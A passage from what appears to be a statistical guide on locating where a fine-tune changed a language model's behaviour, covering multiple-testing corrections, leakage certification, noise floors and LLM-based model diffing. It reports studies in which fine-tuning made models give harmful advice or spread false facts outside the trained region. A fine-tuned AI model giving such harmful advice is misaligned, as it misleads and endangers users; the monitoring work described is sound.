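The developer can also do the permutation test by group, swapping the labels on all the prompts from a template together. With ten templates there are only 1,024 ways to do this, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is about 0.002. That is too large to pass a Bonferroni correction for 500 regions, no matter how large the effect is. Passing would require at least 15 templates.

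Whether to swap by prompt or by template depends on the claim. In the pharmacy example, swapping by prompt would correctly show that the fine-tune changed the response to some dose questions, but a claim about dose questions in general needs evidence from many templates.

### Asking whether the effect varies at all

The developer can run one test of whether the effect varies between prompts, instead of testing 500 regions separately. *K-Anonymous A/B Testing* (2025) describes an F-test for user segments, which compares a regression that gives each segment its own effect with one that gives them all the same effect. This test suits a modest number of segments chosen beforehand. With 500 segments, it could miss one strong effect if the other 499 are zero.

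The regression of held-out change scores on τ̂, which Chernozhukov and colleagues use to judge a fit, can also test whether the effect varies. A slope significantly above zero indicates that it does. Otherwise, the effect may be constant, or τ̂ may be a poor predictor.

A simulated placebo shows why this check is necessary. A random forest trained on 500 units predicted effects that varied from unit to unit, although the true effect was zero for every unit. Regressing the outcomes of 500 held-out units on those predictions removed most of the false variation, cutting the error by 68%, and the test did not reject the hypothesis of zero effect.

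They also applied the method to an experiment that encouraged vaccination in Indian villages. On average, a package of incentives, reminders and local ambassadors led to about 2.8 more measles vaccinations per village each month. The slope was 1.05, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.26. Vaccinations rose by 13.2 a month in the fifth of villages with the highest predicted effects and fell by 8.0 in the fifth with the lowest.

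These figures are medians over 250 random splits. Chernozhukov and colleagues advise against doubling the median p-value. They prove that the undoubled median is also valid under an extra condition, which they could check only numerically. Doubling makes little difference to a very small p-value, so a developer making an important claim may as well double the median.

The targeting curve avoids having to choose the number of groups. The developer ranks held-out prompts by predicted effect and calculates

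TOC(u) = mean change in the top share u of the ranking − mean change over all prompts

where TOC stands for targeting operator characteristic. With a perfect ranking in the weapons example, the curve is 33.5 points at the top 2%, 23.5 at the top 6% and 6 at the top 20%. It always reaches zero at 100%. If the ranking contains no information about the effect, the true curve is zero everywhere.

*Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the curve with a weighted average. The AUTOC is the area under the curve, so it weights every share u equally, while the Qini coefficient weights each share by its size. In the example, the part of the curve up to the top 6% accounts for 38% of the AUTOC but only 7% of the Qini coefficient, so the AUTOC is probably the better choice when a fine-tune has affected a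 small region.

To test for variation, the developer divides the AUTOC by its standard error. For the soldiers in the combat-stress study, Sverdrup and colleagues found an AUTOC of 0.063 with a standard error of 0.028, which gives a p-value of 0.02. Yadlowsky and colleagues found no significant variation in two trials of blood pressure treatment but clear variation in a large marketing trial.

Yadlowsky and colleagues allow the ranking to come from an estimate of τ(x) or any other score, including a hand-made one, as long as the score doesn't depend on the data used for the test. A developer could rank prompts by how closely they resemble the fine-tuning examples, then use one test to learn whether the changes are concentrated near those examples.

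For split traffic, *ML-assisted Randomization Tests for Detecting Treatment Effects in A/B Experiments* (2025) describes a permutation test of whether the effect is constant. The analyst subtracts a candidate effect from the fine-tuned model's outcomes, shuffles the assignments to get a p-value, repeats this for a range of candidates, and keeps the largest p-value. The test suits continuous scores better than refusals, which are recorded as 0 or 1. Subtracting 1.5 percentage points from those gives −0.015 or 0.985, which never occur in the base model's outcomes, so a flexible method could tell the two models apart even if the effect were constant.

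### Why a positive test does not locate the region

In the weapons example, any ranking that puts the weapons requests first will give a strongly positive result, even if the fine-tune did not affect the dose questions. From that result, the developer would learn only that the intended change had happened. As in a subgroup search, they should set aside the targeted prompts and repeat the test on the rest.

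Suppose the second test is positive too, and the top 1,000 prompts in the ranking contain the 400 dose questions and 600 unaffected ones. The mean change across all 1,000 is 8 points. The developer knows that the affected prompts are concentrated near the top, but has no rule that separates them from the unaffected ones.

Comparing the most and least affected groups can suggest such a rule. Before the program began in the Indian villages, about 13% of children where it would work best had received the measles vaccine by 15 months of age, compared with 24% where it would work worst. Chernozhukov and colleagues warn that earlier vaccination rates could be a proxy for something else. A developer who gets an idea for a rule this way still has to test it on other prompts.

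### How A/B testing platforms handle it

Companies that run many experiments face the same problem with groups of users. At Snap, Xie, Chen and Shi (2018), in *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments*, simulated 30 groups with no effect, and testing each at the 5% level flagged three of them. Their remedy has four steps:

1. For each user, calculate Y × (W − e)/(e(1 − e)), which equals the user's treatment effect on average. (This is the DR-learner's pseudo-outcome with both predictions set to zero.)
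2. Subtract the estimated average effect.
3. Test whether the mean of the result differs from zero in each group.
4. Apply Benjamini-Hochberg to the p-values.

In a real experiment, with q at 20%, they found that a new layout had much worse effects in English-speaking countries than elsewhere. They then worked out that the layout favored non-English content and suppressed high-quality content in English.

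Subtracting the average effect makes sense for a product change that affects nearly everyone, but it can mislead a developer studying a narrow fine-tune. The fine-tune has zero effect on the 9,400 everyday prompts, which is 1.5 points below the average. That difference has a z of about 7, so the procedure would flag the unaffected prompts. Testing each region's mean change against zero avoids this.

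In simulations with correlated user properties, Xie and colleagues found that Benjamini-Hochberg allowed too many false discoveries when effects were small. They use knockoffs for that case. The analyst creates a fake copy of every descriptor, with the same correlations to the other descriptors but no connection of its own to the outcome. A lasso regression then selects from the real and fake descriptors together. The number of fakes that score higher than their originals indicates how many of the selected descriptors are likely to be false.

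Knockoffs could help a developer with overlapping tags for medicine, health and drugs, but they work poorly when only one or two tags matter. With the threshold that Xie and colleagues use, the method selects either at least 1/q descriptors (five at q = 20%) or none. This may be why it selected nothing in another Snap experiment where Benjamini-Hochberg selected one group.

Bao and colleagues instead adjust Benjamini-Hochberg using the estimated correlations between tests. This increased power by about 3% on average in their simulations. They tested many metrics rather than many groups of users, but a developer could estimate the correlations between overlapping regions in a similar way.

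Platforms disagree about which error rate to control. Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, argues from experience at Spotify that teams deciding whether to ship a product need to control the family-wise error rate, because each false finding leads a team to ship something useless. He cites an estimate that about 70% of effects tested on another platform were truly zero, and that 18–25% of its significant results were false even with a single metric per test. Bonferroni also provides matching confidence intervals, which use α/m instead of α for m tests, whereas ordinary intervals are too narrow after Benjamini-Hochberg.

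Across 1,296 Spotify experiments, the choice of correction made a moderate difference. The share of comparisons that met the criteria for shipping was 32.3% without a correction, 28.0% with Benjamini-Hochberg, 27.7% with Holm and 23.1% with Bonferroni. Holm let through almost as many comparisons as Benjamini-Hochberg while controlling the stricter error rate. Holm's advantage over Bonferroni fell from 4.5 percentage points to 0.5 when Schultzberg also counted guardrail metrics, which only have to avoid getting worse.

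A developer might treat regions as guardrails and release a fine-tune only if tests show that refusals rose by less than 5 points in every region. By Schultzberg's reasoning, adding regions then makes the developer less likely to release a bad fine-tune but more likely to block a good one. The developer would need more prompts per region but would not need a stricter significance level.

*K-Anonymous A/B Testing* instead suggests that Benjamini-Hochberg may be more appropriate for discovering user segments if a follow-up test will check each segment before anyone acts on it. A false positive then does little harm. The two positions are compatible because they concern different decisions. A developer can use Benjamini-Hochberg to choose which regions to collect new prompts for, then use Holm or Bonferroni for the claims in a release report.

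Newer tools make it easy to run many such comparisons. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) describes Netflix software that shows effects by member segment by default. In one observational study, the average effect on retention was positive, but one of four segments gained almost nothing from higher doses of the treatment. Four segments are few enough to test safely with any correction. But a default display adds several comparisons to every study, so a company with hundreds of studies should expect some apparent differences to be due to chance. The evalci library guards against selective reporting by correcting across all the model comparisons it runs, including those the user might not have reported.

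### A prompt wrapper tested in thirteen ways

One worked example comes from medicine, although it tested a prompt and not a fine-tune. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) compared a standard prompt with a "wrapper", a set of instructions to list the evidence present and missing and to avoid a definite diagnosis if the evidence is insufficient. Four models each answered 300 medical questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 pairs of answers. Another language model judged the answers for unsafe overconfidence, such as a definite diagnosis from incomplete information.

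The rate fell from 49.3% to 24.7%. Afrasyab ran thirteen McNemar tests: one overall, four by model, three by dataset and five by how the study had altered the question. With either the Holm or the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, every result stayed significant except the one for diagnostic cases with full information. For those cases, the rate fell by 6.7 points, with an interval from −1.8 to 15.2 and a Holm-adjusted p-value of 0.16.

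The corrections made little difference because most of the effects were large. The full-information interval included zero before any correction. The choice of procedure can matter, as it does for Grok 4.3. Its p-value was 0.007, which Bonferroni would multiply by 13 to give 0.09, but it passes Holm because nearly all the other p-values were smaller.

The tests also overlapped heavily, since each pair counted in four of them. Of the 600 pairs in the dataset of real questions from physicians, 572 were also in the group with clinical details removed, so those two tests were nearly the same. The 164 full-information pairs came from only 41 questions, each answered by four models, but McNemar's test treats such pairs as independent.

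A separate test of whether the wrapper's effect differed between models did account for the repeated questions, and it rejected a constant effect (Wald statistic 52.2, p < 0.001). This test used a logistic model, which compares odds instead of percentage points. The last column of the table shows the odds of an unsafe answer with the wrapper divided by the odds without it, calculated from the published rates.

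| Model | Unsafe, standard prompt | Unsafe, wrapper | Reduction | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 15.3% | 43.0 points | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 50.7% | 30.0 points | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 27.0% | 19.3 points | 0.43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% | 5.7% | 6.3 points | 0.44 |

GPT-5.5's reduction is three times Grok's in percentage points, but the odds ratios are almost identical. Grok had much less room to improve. A developer comparing regions with different base refusal rates will face the same ambiguity and should decide which scale matters before testing whether the effect varies.

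Correcting for multiple tests does not protect against a judge's scoring errors. When a different language model scored the same 1,200 pairs, the overall reduction was 13.1 points instead of 24.7. Two physicians reviewed a sample of the responses that only the original judge had called unsafe, and they rated as safe all 46 that they could assess. The gap between the judges was 54 points for Gemini and 5 for Grok, so some of the variation between models may come from the original judge's errors.

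The thirteen tests also covered only one outcome, which counted declining to diagnose as safe even when the question had a clear answer. On 330 pairs with complete information, the wrapper cut correct diagnoses from 80.3% to 50.3%. The drop was 2 points for GPT-5.5 and 58 points for Gemini. A developer should therefore include an outcome that can detect the harm a fine-tune is likely to cause, even though the extra tests make the correction stricter.

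## Checking a region declared before training

The methods so far search for regions after the model has been fine-tuned. A developer can also state before training where behavior should change, then measure how much it changed everywhere else. In the weapons example, the developer would declare "weapons requests" as the region. A change on the dose questions would then count against the fine-tune, even if nobody had thought about them.

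Usama and Qadir designed such a test and measured 256 fine-tuned variants of six models. They also recorded which prompts showed a change in behavior and tried to predict them, so their results matter for search too.

### Committing to a region

They define *leakage* as the share of prompts outside the declared region on which the two models make different decisions:

leakage = P(decision changes | prompt is outside the region)

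The developer commits to the region by publishing a hash, a short code computed from the region's written definition. Anyone can later recompute the hash to check whether the definition has changed. Without this step, the developer could define the region after training to include everything that had changed, then report zero leakage. The developer must also report the region's size, because a region that covers all traffic always has zero leakage.

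A region can be defined by a fixed rule or by a description that a language model applies to each prompt. A description, like a region's name, can cover the wrong prompts. If the language model classifies questions about doses as weapons requests, changes in the fine-tuned model's behavior on those questions will not count as leakage.

Measuring leakage requires only the two models' decisions, not the correct answers. But like any count of disagreements, it includes random variation. With one sampled response per prompt from each model, the two models in the weapons example would disagree on 4.9% of the prompts outside the declared region, while two runs of the base model would disagree on 4.1% of them.

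Usama and Qadir avoid sampling noise by asking multiple-choice questions and taking the option letter with the highest probability as the model's decision. Like temperature zero, this method does not detect shifts in probability that leave the top option the same.

A limit on the overall disagreement rate would be simpler, but it would count the intended change against the fine-tune. One fine-tune changed 23.7% of decisions in a region with 8.9% of the traffic. Those changes alone amount to 2.1% of all decisions, so a 2% limit would reject the fine-tune even if it changed nothing outside the region.

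### A test that can stop at any time

A developer would like to check prompts one by one and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Ordinary confidence intervals don't allow this, because every extra check is another chance to pass by luck. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) describes the same problem, known as peeking, in A/B tests. Usama and Qadir simulated fine-tunes with exactly 2% leakage and recomputed an ordinary upper bound after every five prompts. The bound wrongly certified 33% of them as below 2%, instead of the intended 5%.

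Their alternative works like a series of bets that the leakage is below a tolerance ε:

1. Start with a stake of 1, and choose a guess q that is smaller than ε.
2. For each outside prompt with the same decision from both models, multiply the stake by (1 − q)/(1 − ε). For each changed decision, multiply it by q/ε.
3. Certify the fine-tune when the stake reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an error rate of 5%.

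With ε = 2% and q = 1%, an unchanged decision raises the stake by about 1%, and a changed one halves it. If the true leakage is 2%, the bets are fair, since 0.98 × 1.0102 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 1. If the leakage is higher, the bets lose money on average. The test relies on Ville's inequality, which *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) also explains through betting: the chance of ever doubling one's money in a series of fair bets is at most one half. Likewise, the chance of ever multiplying it by 20 is at most one in 20, so the developer can stop at any time.

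If no decision changes, q = 0 is the fastest guess and needs 149 prompts, about the fewest that any valid test could need. But with the whole stake on q = 0, a single changed decision would lose all of it. Usama and Qadir therefore spread the stake over ten guesses, with half on q = 0, which raises the number of prompts to 172.

They also give a version that doesn't require choosing a tolerance in advance. It produces an upper bound on the leakage that stays valid throughout testing. For a fine-tune with no leakage, this bound falls to 2% after 451 prompts. Both versions need many more prompts when there is some leakage. At a true leakage of 1%, the median number needed for certification was 1,070 with a fixed tolerance and 2,340 without one.

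### How often an unchanged model disagrees with itself

No fine-tune can pass at a tolerance below the noise floor, and some noise remains even without sampling. When Usama and Qadir reran the base models with the prompts batched differently, 0.71% of decisions changed for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.95% for Llama-3.1-8B. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that batching changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, which affects the rounding. When the top two options are almost equally probable, the tiny rounding difference can swap them.

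Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) measured such floors in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* for two models that choose from fixed options. Restarting the server, changing the batch size or switching software changed between 0% and 0.92% of 2,400 decisions. The floor depended on the exact version of the model. They started one compressed version three times with identical settings, and the three pairs of runs differed on 4, 22 and 22 decisions. A developer who made only one comparison could have underestimated the floor by a factor of five, so making several and using the largest difference is safer.

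### How far narrow fine-tunes reached

Usama and Qadir's main dataset had 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains, including medicine, law, science and news. They set aside 30% for use before and during training and measured leakage on the other 70%, half of which they kept untouched until a final check. They did most of the work on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and ran repeats on models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

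The main fine-tunes used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. Three of them used 2,000 examples each. The medical and legal fine-tunes trained the model on questions from those fields, and the "policy" fine-tune trained it to classify science and technology news as business. The table shows results from the first training run of each.

| Model | Fine-tune | Region's share of traffic | Decisions changed inside | Decisions changed outside (leakage) | Share of all changes inside |
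|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Medical | 18.4% | 22.1% | 9.9% | 33.5% |
| Qwen | Legal | 11.1% | 24.2% | 9.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen | Policy | 8.9% | 23.7% | 21.8% | 9.7% |
| Llama | Medical | 18.4% | 23.8% | 15.9% | 25.2% |
| Llama | Legal | 11.1% | 35.9% | 15.6% | 22.3% |
| Llama | Policy | 8.9% | 25.4% | 30.5% | 7.6% |

Across the models and training runs, only about 7–36% of the decisions changed by these three kinds of fine-tune were inside the declared region. Noise can't explain this, since the medical fine-tune's leakage on Qwen was fourteen times the noise floor. The policy fine-tune moved about 83% of the science and technology articles to business, as intended. But on Llama, it changed decisions outside news classification at a higher rate than decisions inside it.

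Larger models also showed leakage, which at 72 billion parameters was about 7% for the medical fine-tune and 14–15% for the policy one. Usama and Qadir also tested ten public fine-tunes of the two main models and found that these changed 6–14% of decisions. A fine-tune that adapted Llama to Russian changed 14.1% of the model's decisions on these English questions.

The main exception was reinforcement learning on math problems with checkable answers. In Qwen and Llama, which could already solve most of the problems, this training changed only 0.8–2.0% of multiple-choice decisions outside mathematics.

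### Which outside decisions changed

Usama and Qadir then tried to predict, before training, which outside decisions would change. They scored each predictor by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen changed decision above a randomly chosen unchanged one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Predictor | Medical and legal | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| A language model's rating of whether the prompt fits the fine-tune's stated topic | 0.50–0.54 | 0.47 |
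| Similarity to the training examples | 0.48–0.57 | 0.42–0.45 |
| The base model's uncertainty | 0.86–0.91 | 0.64 |
| A short pilot run | 0.87–0.90 | 0.96 |

Across all the fine-tunes, including one described below that taught false facts, the two topic-based predictors scored between 0.42 and 0.58. A developer who looks for side effects mainly on prompts that resemble the training data would therefore do little better than picking outside prompts at random.

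The base model's uncertainty, measured by how close its top two options were in probability, predicted changes far better for the medical and legal fine-tunes. Fine-tuning changed 50–60% of decisions when the options were nearly tied, but at most 0.4% when the top option was about 3,000 times as probable as the next. This supports recording the base model's confidence as a descriptor.

Numerical noise also mostly changes close decisions, so a search that uses this descriptor could return "uncertain prompts" even when comparing a model with itself. Usama and Qadir checked for this by excluding the closest decisions, using a cutoff above which the base model disagreed with itself less than 0.1% of the time. The medical fine-tune's leakage on Qwen fell only from 9.9% to 8.6%, so most of it was not due to numerical noise.

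For the pilot run, they trained with a different random seed for a quarter of the usual steps. They recorded which of the set-aside decisions changed, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the changes from properties of the base model's answers. The regression scored at least 0.85 in seven of eight cases. A developer could use such a pilot to decide where to sample more prompts before the full fine-tune exists. Even with good predictions, though, a developer would have had to declare 19–40% of the traffic to keep leakage at 5%.

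Studies of compressed models also found that uncertainty predicts changes. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that answers were more likely to change when the top two options were close. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) studied models converted to run on a device. It found that closeness predicted changes with an AUROC of at least 0.90 when the conversion preserved accuracy, but not when it changed a large share of the answers. Fine-tunes seem to follow a similar pattern, in which mild disturbances change close decisions, while a newly learned rule can also override confident ones.

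### A region defined by answer letters

The policy fine-tune learned such a rule. The news questions always listed business as option C, and science and technology as option D, so the training examples fit two rules equally well: "file science news under business" and "answer C instead of D". Outside the news questions, 82–84% of the changed decisions moved to C and none moved to D.

A search using topic tags would have found changes in nearly every domain but no topic that explained them. The base model's preferred letter would probably have explained them much better.

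Usama and Qadir confirmed the explanation by shuffling the options in the training examples. Leakage fell from 21.8% to 7.9% on Qwen and from 30.5% to 11.4% on Llama, and the intended change remained. The remaining leakage was still about ten times the noise floor, so the letter rule was not the only cause.

Qwen apparently learned an even broader rule from the fine-tune on false facts, which was to avoid the base model's answer everywhere. The training data contained 400 false statements, and every target was an option that the base model treated as wrong. After training, Qwen changed 98% of its decisions outside the declared region, and its accuracy there fell to 7.6%, compared with the 28.6% expected from guessing. Adding 400 true facts to the training data cut leakage to 12.1%.

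### Whether another training run changes the same prompts

The set of affected prompts was fairly stable between training runs. For the medical, legal and policy fine-tunes, the sets of prompts that changed outside the declared region had a Jaccard index of 0.61–0.78 between two seeds, compared with 0.05–0.19 if the changes had been independent. A region that a developer finds in one checkpoint will therefore often reappear if they train again, although the size of the effect can differ. For example, the policy fine-tune's leakage on Qwen was 21.8% with one seed and 16.3% with another.

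Different fine-tunes also changed many of the same prompts, with an overlap index of 0.15–0.35, compared with 0.04–0.12 for independent changes. Of the medical and legal fine-tunes' changes outside the declared region, 74–85% also occurred in at least two other fine-tuned models. A region found after a medical fine-tune may therefore have little to do with medicine and consist of prompts that almost any training would disturb. Comparing it against a placebo fine-tune on neutral examples would help a developer tell whether the changes are specific to the medical training. The policy fine-tune was more distinctive, with 38–53% of its outside changes found in no other model.

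### When low leakage hides a rewritten group

None of the ordinary LoRA fine-tunes passed the test, even at a tolerance of 5%. To reduce leakage, Usama and Qadir used *anchoring*, which adds a training penalty when the model's probabilities on a set of unlabeled prompts move away from the base model's. They measured this movement by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Across all 256 variants, the average KL divergence on outside prompts had a rank correlation of 0.94 with leakage.

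On Qwen, anchoring cut leakage from 21.8% to 1.6% for the policy fine-tune and from 9.9% to 3.3% for the medical fine-tune. With a suitable penalty weight, all three kinds of fine-tune passed at 5% on both main models, after 200 to 1,750 prompts. Anchoring preserved the intended policy change, but Qwen lost part of its small gain in medical accuracy.

Anchoring also reduced leakage to 5.3% on Qwen and 7.3% on Llama for the false-facts fine-tune without the added true facts. Both models would have passed at a tolerance of 10%, but they changed 89–90% of their decisions on one group of outside prompts. These prompts were questions about other subjects that shared a relation and answer options with an edited fact. For example, if an edit gave one landmark a new location, the question might be where a different landmark is.

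These questions made up only 3.6% of the traffic but, based on the published rates, accounted for about 60% of Qwen's leakage. As with the dose questions, the average hid a large change in a small group. Usama and Qadir recommend declaring important groups and testing them separately, but the developer must know which groups those are. A search among the outside prompts could find others, so it is worth running even after a fine-tune passes.

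Small amounts of leakage also add up over repeated updates. After Usama and Qadir applied four ordinary fine-tunes in sequence, Llama's decisions differed from the original model's on 41.1% of the traffic, counting only differences outside all four declared regions. With anchoring, the figure was 5.8%.

### Longer answers and other settings

Most of these results concern the choice of a single letter. When the anchored models wrote out their answers to the same kinds of questions, 1.6–3.4% of the answers changed, against a floor of 0.2–0.5%. Open-ended chat was much noisier, because one different word early in a response can alter everything after it. The ordinary fine-tunes changed the substance of 40–51% of responses, compared with 11–21% for unchanged models run with different batching. No model, including the unchanged ones, passed at 5% or 10%.

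A search can work with a higher floor than a certificate can, because it only needs to find places where the change exceeds the floor. But the floor may differ between regions, so the developer should measure it in each region they report.

Reducing a response to one decision, such as whether it is a refusal, also helps. On 720 unsafe prompts, rebatching changed 1.0% of Qwen's refusal decisions and 0.3% of Llama's, while the medical fine-tunes changed 1.4–2.1%. These were mostly easy cases, since the base models refused about 96–97% of the prompts. On the XSTest subset, rebatching changed 3% of Qwen's decisions. A language model judged both the refusals and the chat responses, and Usama and Qadir did not measure its error rate.

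A result also applies only to the settings tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes versions of a reasoning model fine-tuned on medical advice, with a different share of harmful advice in each. With reasoning on, versions trained on up to three-quarters harmful advice did not give detectably different test answers from a version trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same models' answers became steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A developer who expects users to turn reasoning off should test that setting too.

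### Testing declared slices for harm

Two other studies from 2026 test whether an update made a model worse, rather than whether its decisions changed. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) have the developer fix beforehand a set of slices and the largest acceptable drop in score for each. The developer releases the new model only if the data show that the drop is within the limit in every slice, and otherwise keeps the old one.

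They contrast this with the common practice of releasing a model when no test finds significant harm. In a simulation with 32 slices of 512 examples, the new model's score fell by 2.2 points in one slice, just over the limit of 2. This model passed in 99.7% of trials under the common practice and in 2.6% under their exact test. Adding slices doesn't require a stricter significance level, because to be released, a harmful model would still have to pass in the slice where it does harm.

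The check requires a lot of data. A small experiment on handwritten digits used 35–37 test images per class and a limit of 3 points. With so few images, the general-purpose bound it used has a margin of about 41 points at the 5% level, so every proposed model failed. A new model that scored exactly the same as the old one would need about 6,700 images per class to pass.

Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, reduces the number of labels needed by asking people to label only prompts on which the two models disagree, since neither model can be more accurate where they give the same answer. If the overall disagreement rate is below the tolerance, no labels are needed. Updates that did need labels took a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for labeling every prompt. Balachandran reports a separate verdict for each slice and therefore divides the permitted error rate among them,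 whereas Zhang and colleagues make one decision about the whole model.

Tests for harm can miss changes that a leakage test would catch. The medical fine-tune slightly raised Qwen's accuracy outside medicine, so a test that treated everything outside medicine as one slice would find no harm, despite the leakage. A leakage test can also reject a fine-tune whose only changes outside the declared region are improvements, so a developer who would welcome such improvements needs a test for harm as well.

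## Asking language models to describe the difference

The methods so far require the developer to choose an outcome in advance. A developer who measures only refusals won't notice if the fine-tuned model has also started to invent facts. A language model can instead read both models' responses to the same prompt and list differences of any kind. When a difference recurs in many pairs of responses, it can write a *difference description*, a sentence on how the two models' responses differ, such as "the fine-tuned model gives shorter answers".

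### The pipeline step by step

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used this version:

1. Collect one response from each model to each of 1,000 WildChat prompts.
2. Show each pair to a language model, which lists the differences and notes which response shows each property more strongly.
3. Replace the two models' names with a neutral placeholder, embed every listed difference, and cluster the embeddings.
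4. Have the language model summarize each cluster in one sentence.
5. Attach the sentence to the model that most of the differences in the cluster pointed to. Discard the cluster if that model accounts for less than 65% of them.
6. Check each sentence on the same pairs and drop it if it points to the wrong model. Then test it on pairs from 500 other prompts.

The placeholder in step 3 puts "Model A is wordier" and "Model B is wordier" in the same cluster. If chance alone made each model wordier half the time, the cluster would be evenly split, and step 5 would remove it. If the names were left in, the differences might form two clusters, and each would look one-sided.

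For step 6, a judge reads the sentence, the prompt and the two responses, which are shown in random order. It picks the response that fits the sentence better or answers that neither fits better. The judge doesn't know which model wrote which response or which response the sentence is supposed to fit.

Proposing descriptions from a few examples and checking them on many predates this pipeline. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, showed GPT-3 five texts from each of two collections and asked how the collections differed. Only a few texts fit in GPT-3's prompt at a time, so they generated 60 candidate descriptions from different samples. A second model then ranked the candidates by how well they separated 400 random pairs of texts. They tested this on 54 pairs of collections that people had already described. A small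 version of GPT-3 alone came close to the human description 7% of the time. Fine-tuning it and adding the ranking step raised this to 61%, and a larger GPT-3 reached 76%.

A year later, in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added a goal, such as "comparing the side effects of drug A and drug B", so that the system would ignore irrelevant differences. They also held out half of each collection to evaluate the descriptions. They warn that their system finds correlations rather than causes, since the patients who take drug A may differ from those who take drug B in other ways. Such differences are much less of a problem with paired data.

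*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to pairs of language models. The system looks for "vibes", scales such as formal to friendly. Two judges compare each pair of responses on each scale in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. The system drops scales on which the judges often disagree or the two models barely differ. It then trains a classifier to guess from the remaining scales which model wrote which response, and looks for new scales in the pairs that the classifier got wrong. The classifier was right 80% of the time on responses from Llama-3-70b and GPT-4.

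Dunlap and colleagues also compared their system's results with ten differences that human annotators had listed between answers by people and by GPT-3.5. The system found most of them but missed that GPT-3.5 may fabricate facts. They attribute this to the language model that proposed the differences, which probably has the same weakness. A developer who uses a language model to find problems should expect it to miss some of the problems it shares.

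### Accuracy and frequency

Kempf and colleagues score each description with two numbers from the held-out pairs:

frequency = pairs where the judge picks a response / all pairs

accuracy = pairs where the judge picks the expected model / pairs where the judge picks a response

Earlier work combined a description's frequency and accuracy into one score, equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). Kempf and colleagues separate them because very different descriptions can have the same combined score. A description that applies to 10% of pairs and is always right scores 0.1, the same as one that applies to every pair and is right 55% of the time.

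The combined score is the mean of D, where D is 1 when the judge picks the expected model, −1 when it picks the other and 0 when it picks neither. The pipeline therefore estimates an average effect on an outcome that a language model proposed. Like the average refusal rate, this average can easily hide a region where the effect is different.

In the weapons example, the sentence "the fine-tuned model refuses more often" would have a frequency of 5.6%, the rate at which the two models disagree. Its accuracy would be only 63%, because most of the disagreements are chance refusals of everyday prompts, which either model may make. With 500 held-out prompts, the judge would pick a response in about 28 pairs, and the fine-tuned model's response in about 18 of those, which could easily happen by chance.

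The pipeline might discard the sentence before that point. Among 1,000 discovery prompts, the models would disagree on about 56, and if all those refusals formed one cluster, about 63% would come from the fine-tuned model. That is just under the 65% cutoff, so the pipeline would discard the cluster more often than not. If the listed differences mentioned the topic and the clustering kept the dose questions separate, nine or ten of about eleven refusals would come from the fine-tuned model, and the pipeline would keep the cluster. Whether the pipeline finds the change may depend on how specifically the language model describes each difference.

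### Harmful advice in 17 of 500 pairs

Kempf and colleagues first compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which makes the model give harmful advice on other subjects too. They used the pipeline described above and a second method based on sparse autoencoders. The table shows some of the descriptions, shortened. The last column is the combined score, calculated from the published figures.

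| Method | The fine-tuned model … | Accuracy | Frequency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description pipeline | gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 0.03 |
| Description pipeline | gives much shorter responses | 94.2% | 82.6% | 0.73 |
| Description pipeline | states false or unsupported information | 71.3% | 39.1% | 0.17 |
| Sparse autoencoder | gives counter-intuitive or potentially harmful advice, often oversimplified | 96.5% | 17.2% | 0.16 |
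| Sparse autoencoder | promotes aggressive or rapid growth strategies, using more pronouns that refer back | 82.4% | 3.4% | 0.02 |

The harmful advice matters most to a developer, but it ranks far below the shorter responses on the combined score. Its 3.4% frequency corresponds to 17 of the 500 held-out pairs, and the judge picked the fine-tuned model in all 17. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 1 in 65,000, which would pass a strict correction for the number of descriptions tested. The last description in the table is also based on 17 pairs, and the judge picked the fine-tuned model in 14 of them. Its p-value is about 1.3%, which is weak evidence when the method produces 40 descriptions.

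The wording of a description affects these figures too. The autoencoder's version of the harmful-advice finding also covers advice that is merely counter-intuitive, and it applied to five times as many pairs (17.2% versus 3.4%). These percentages don't measure how often the fine-tuned model gives bad advice, because the judge should answer "neither" when both responses are equally harmful, and those pairs don't count.

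### Comparison with sparse-autoencoder features

The second method is adapted from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). It passes every response from both models through a third language model, the "reader", and uses a sparse autoencoder to convert the reader's internal state into 65,536 features. It compares how often each feature is active in the two models' responses. A language model then names the features with the largest gaps and summarizes them as descriptions. Kempf and colleagues changed the method so that the reader also receives the prompt, since "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?"

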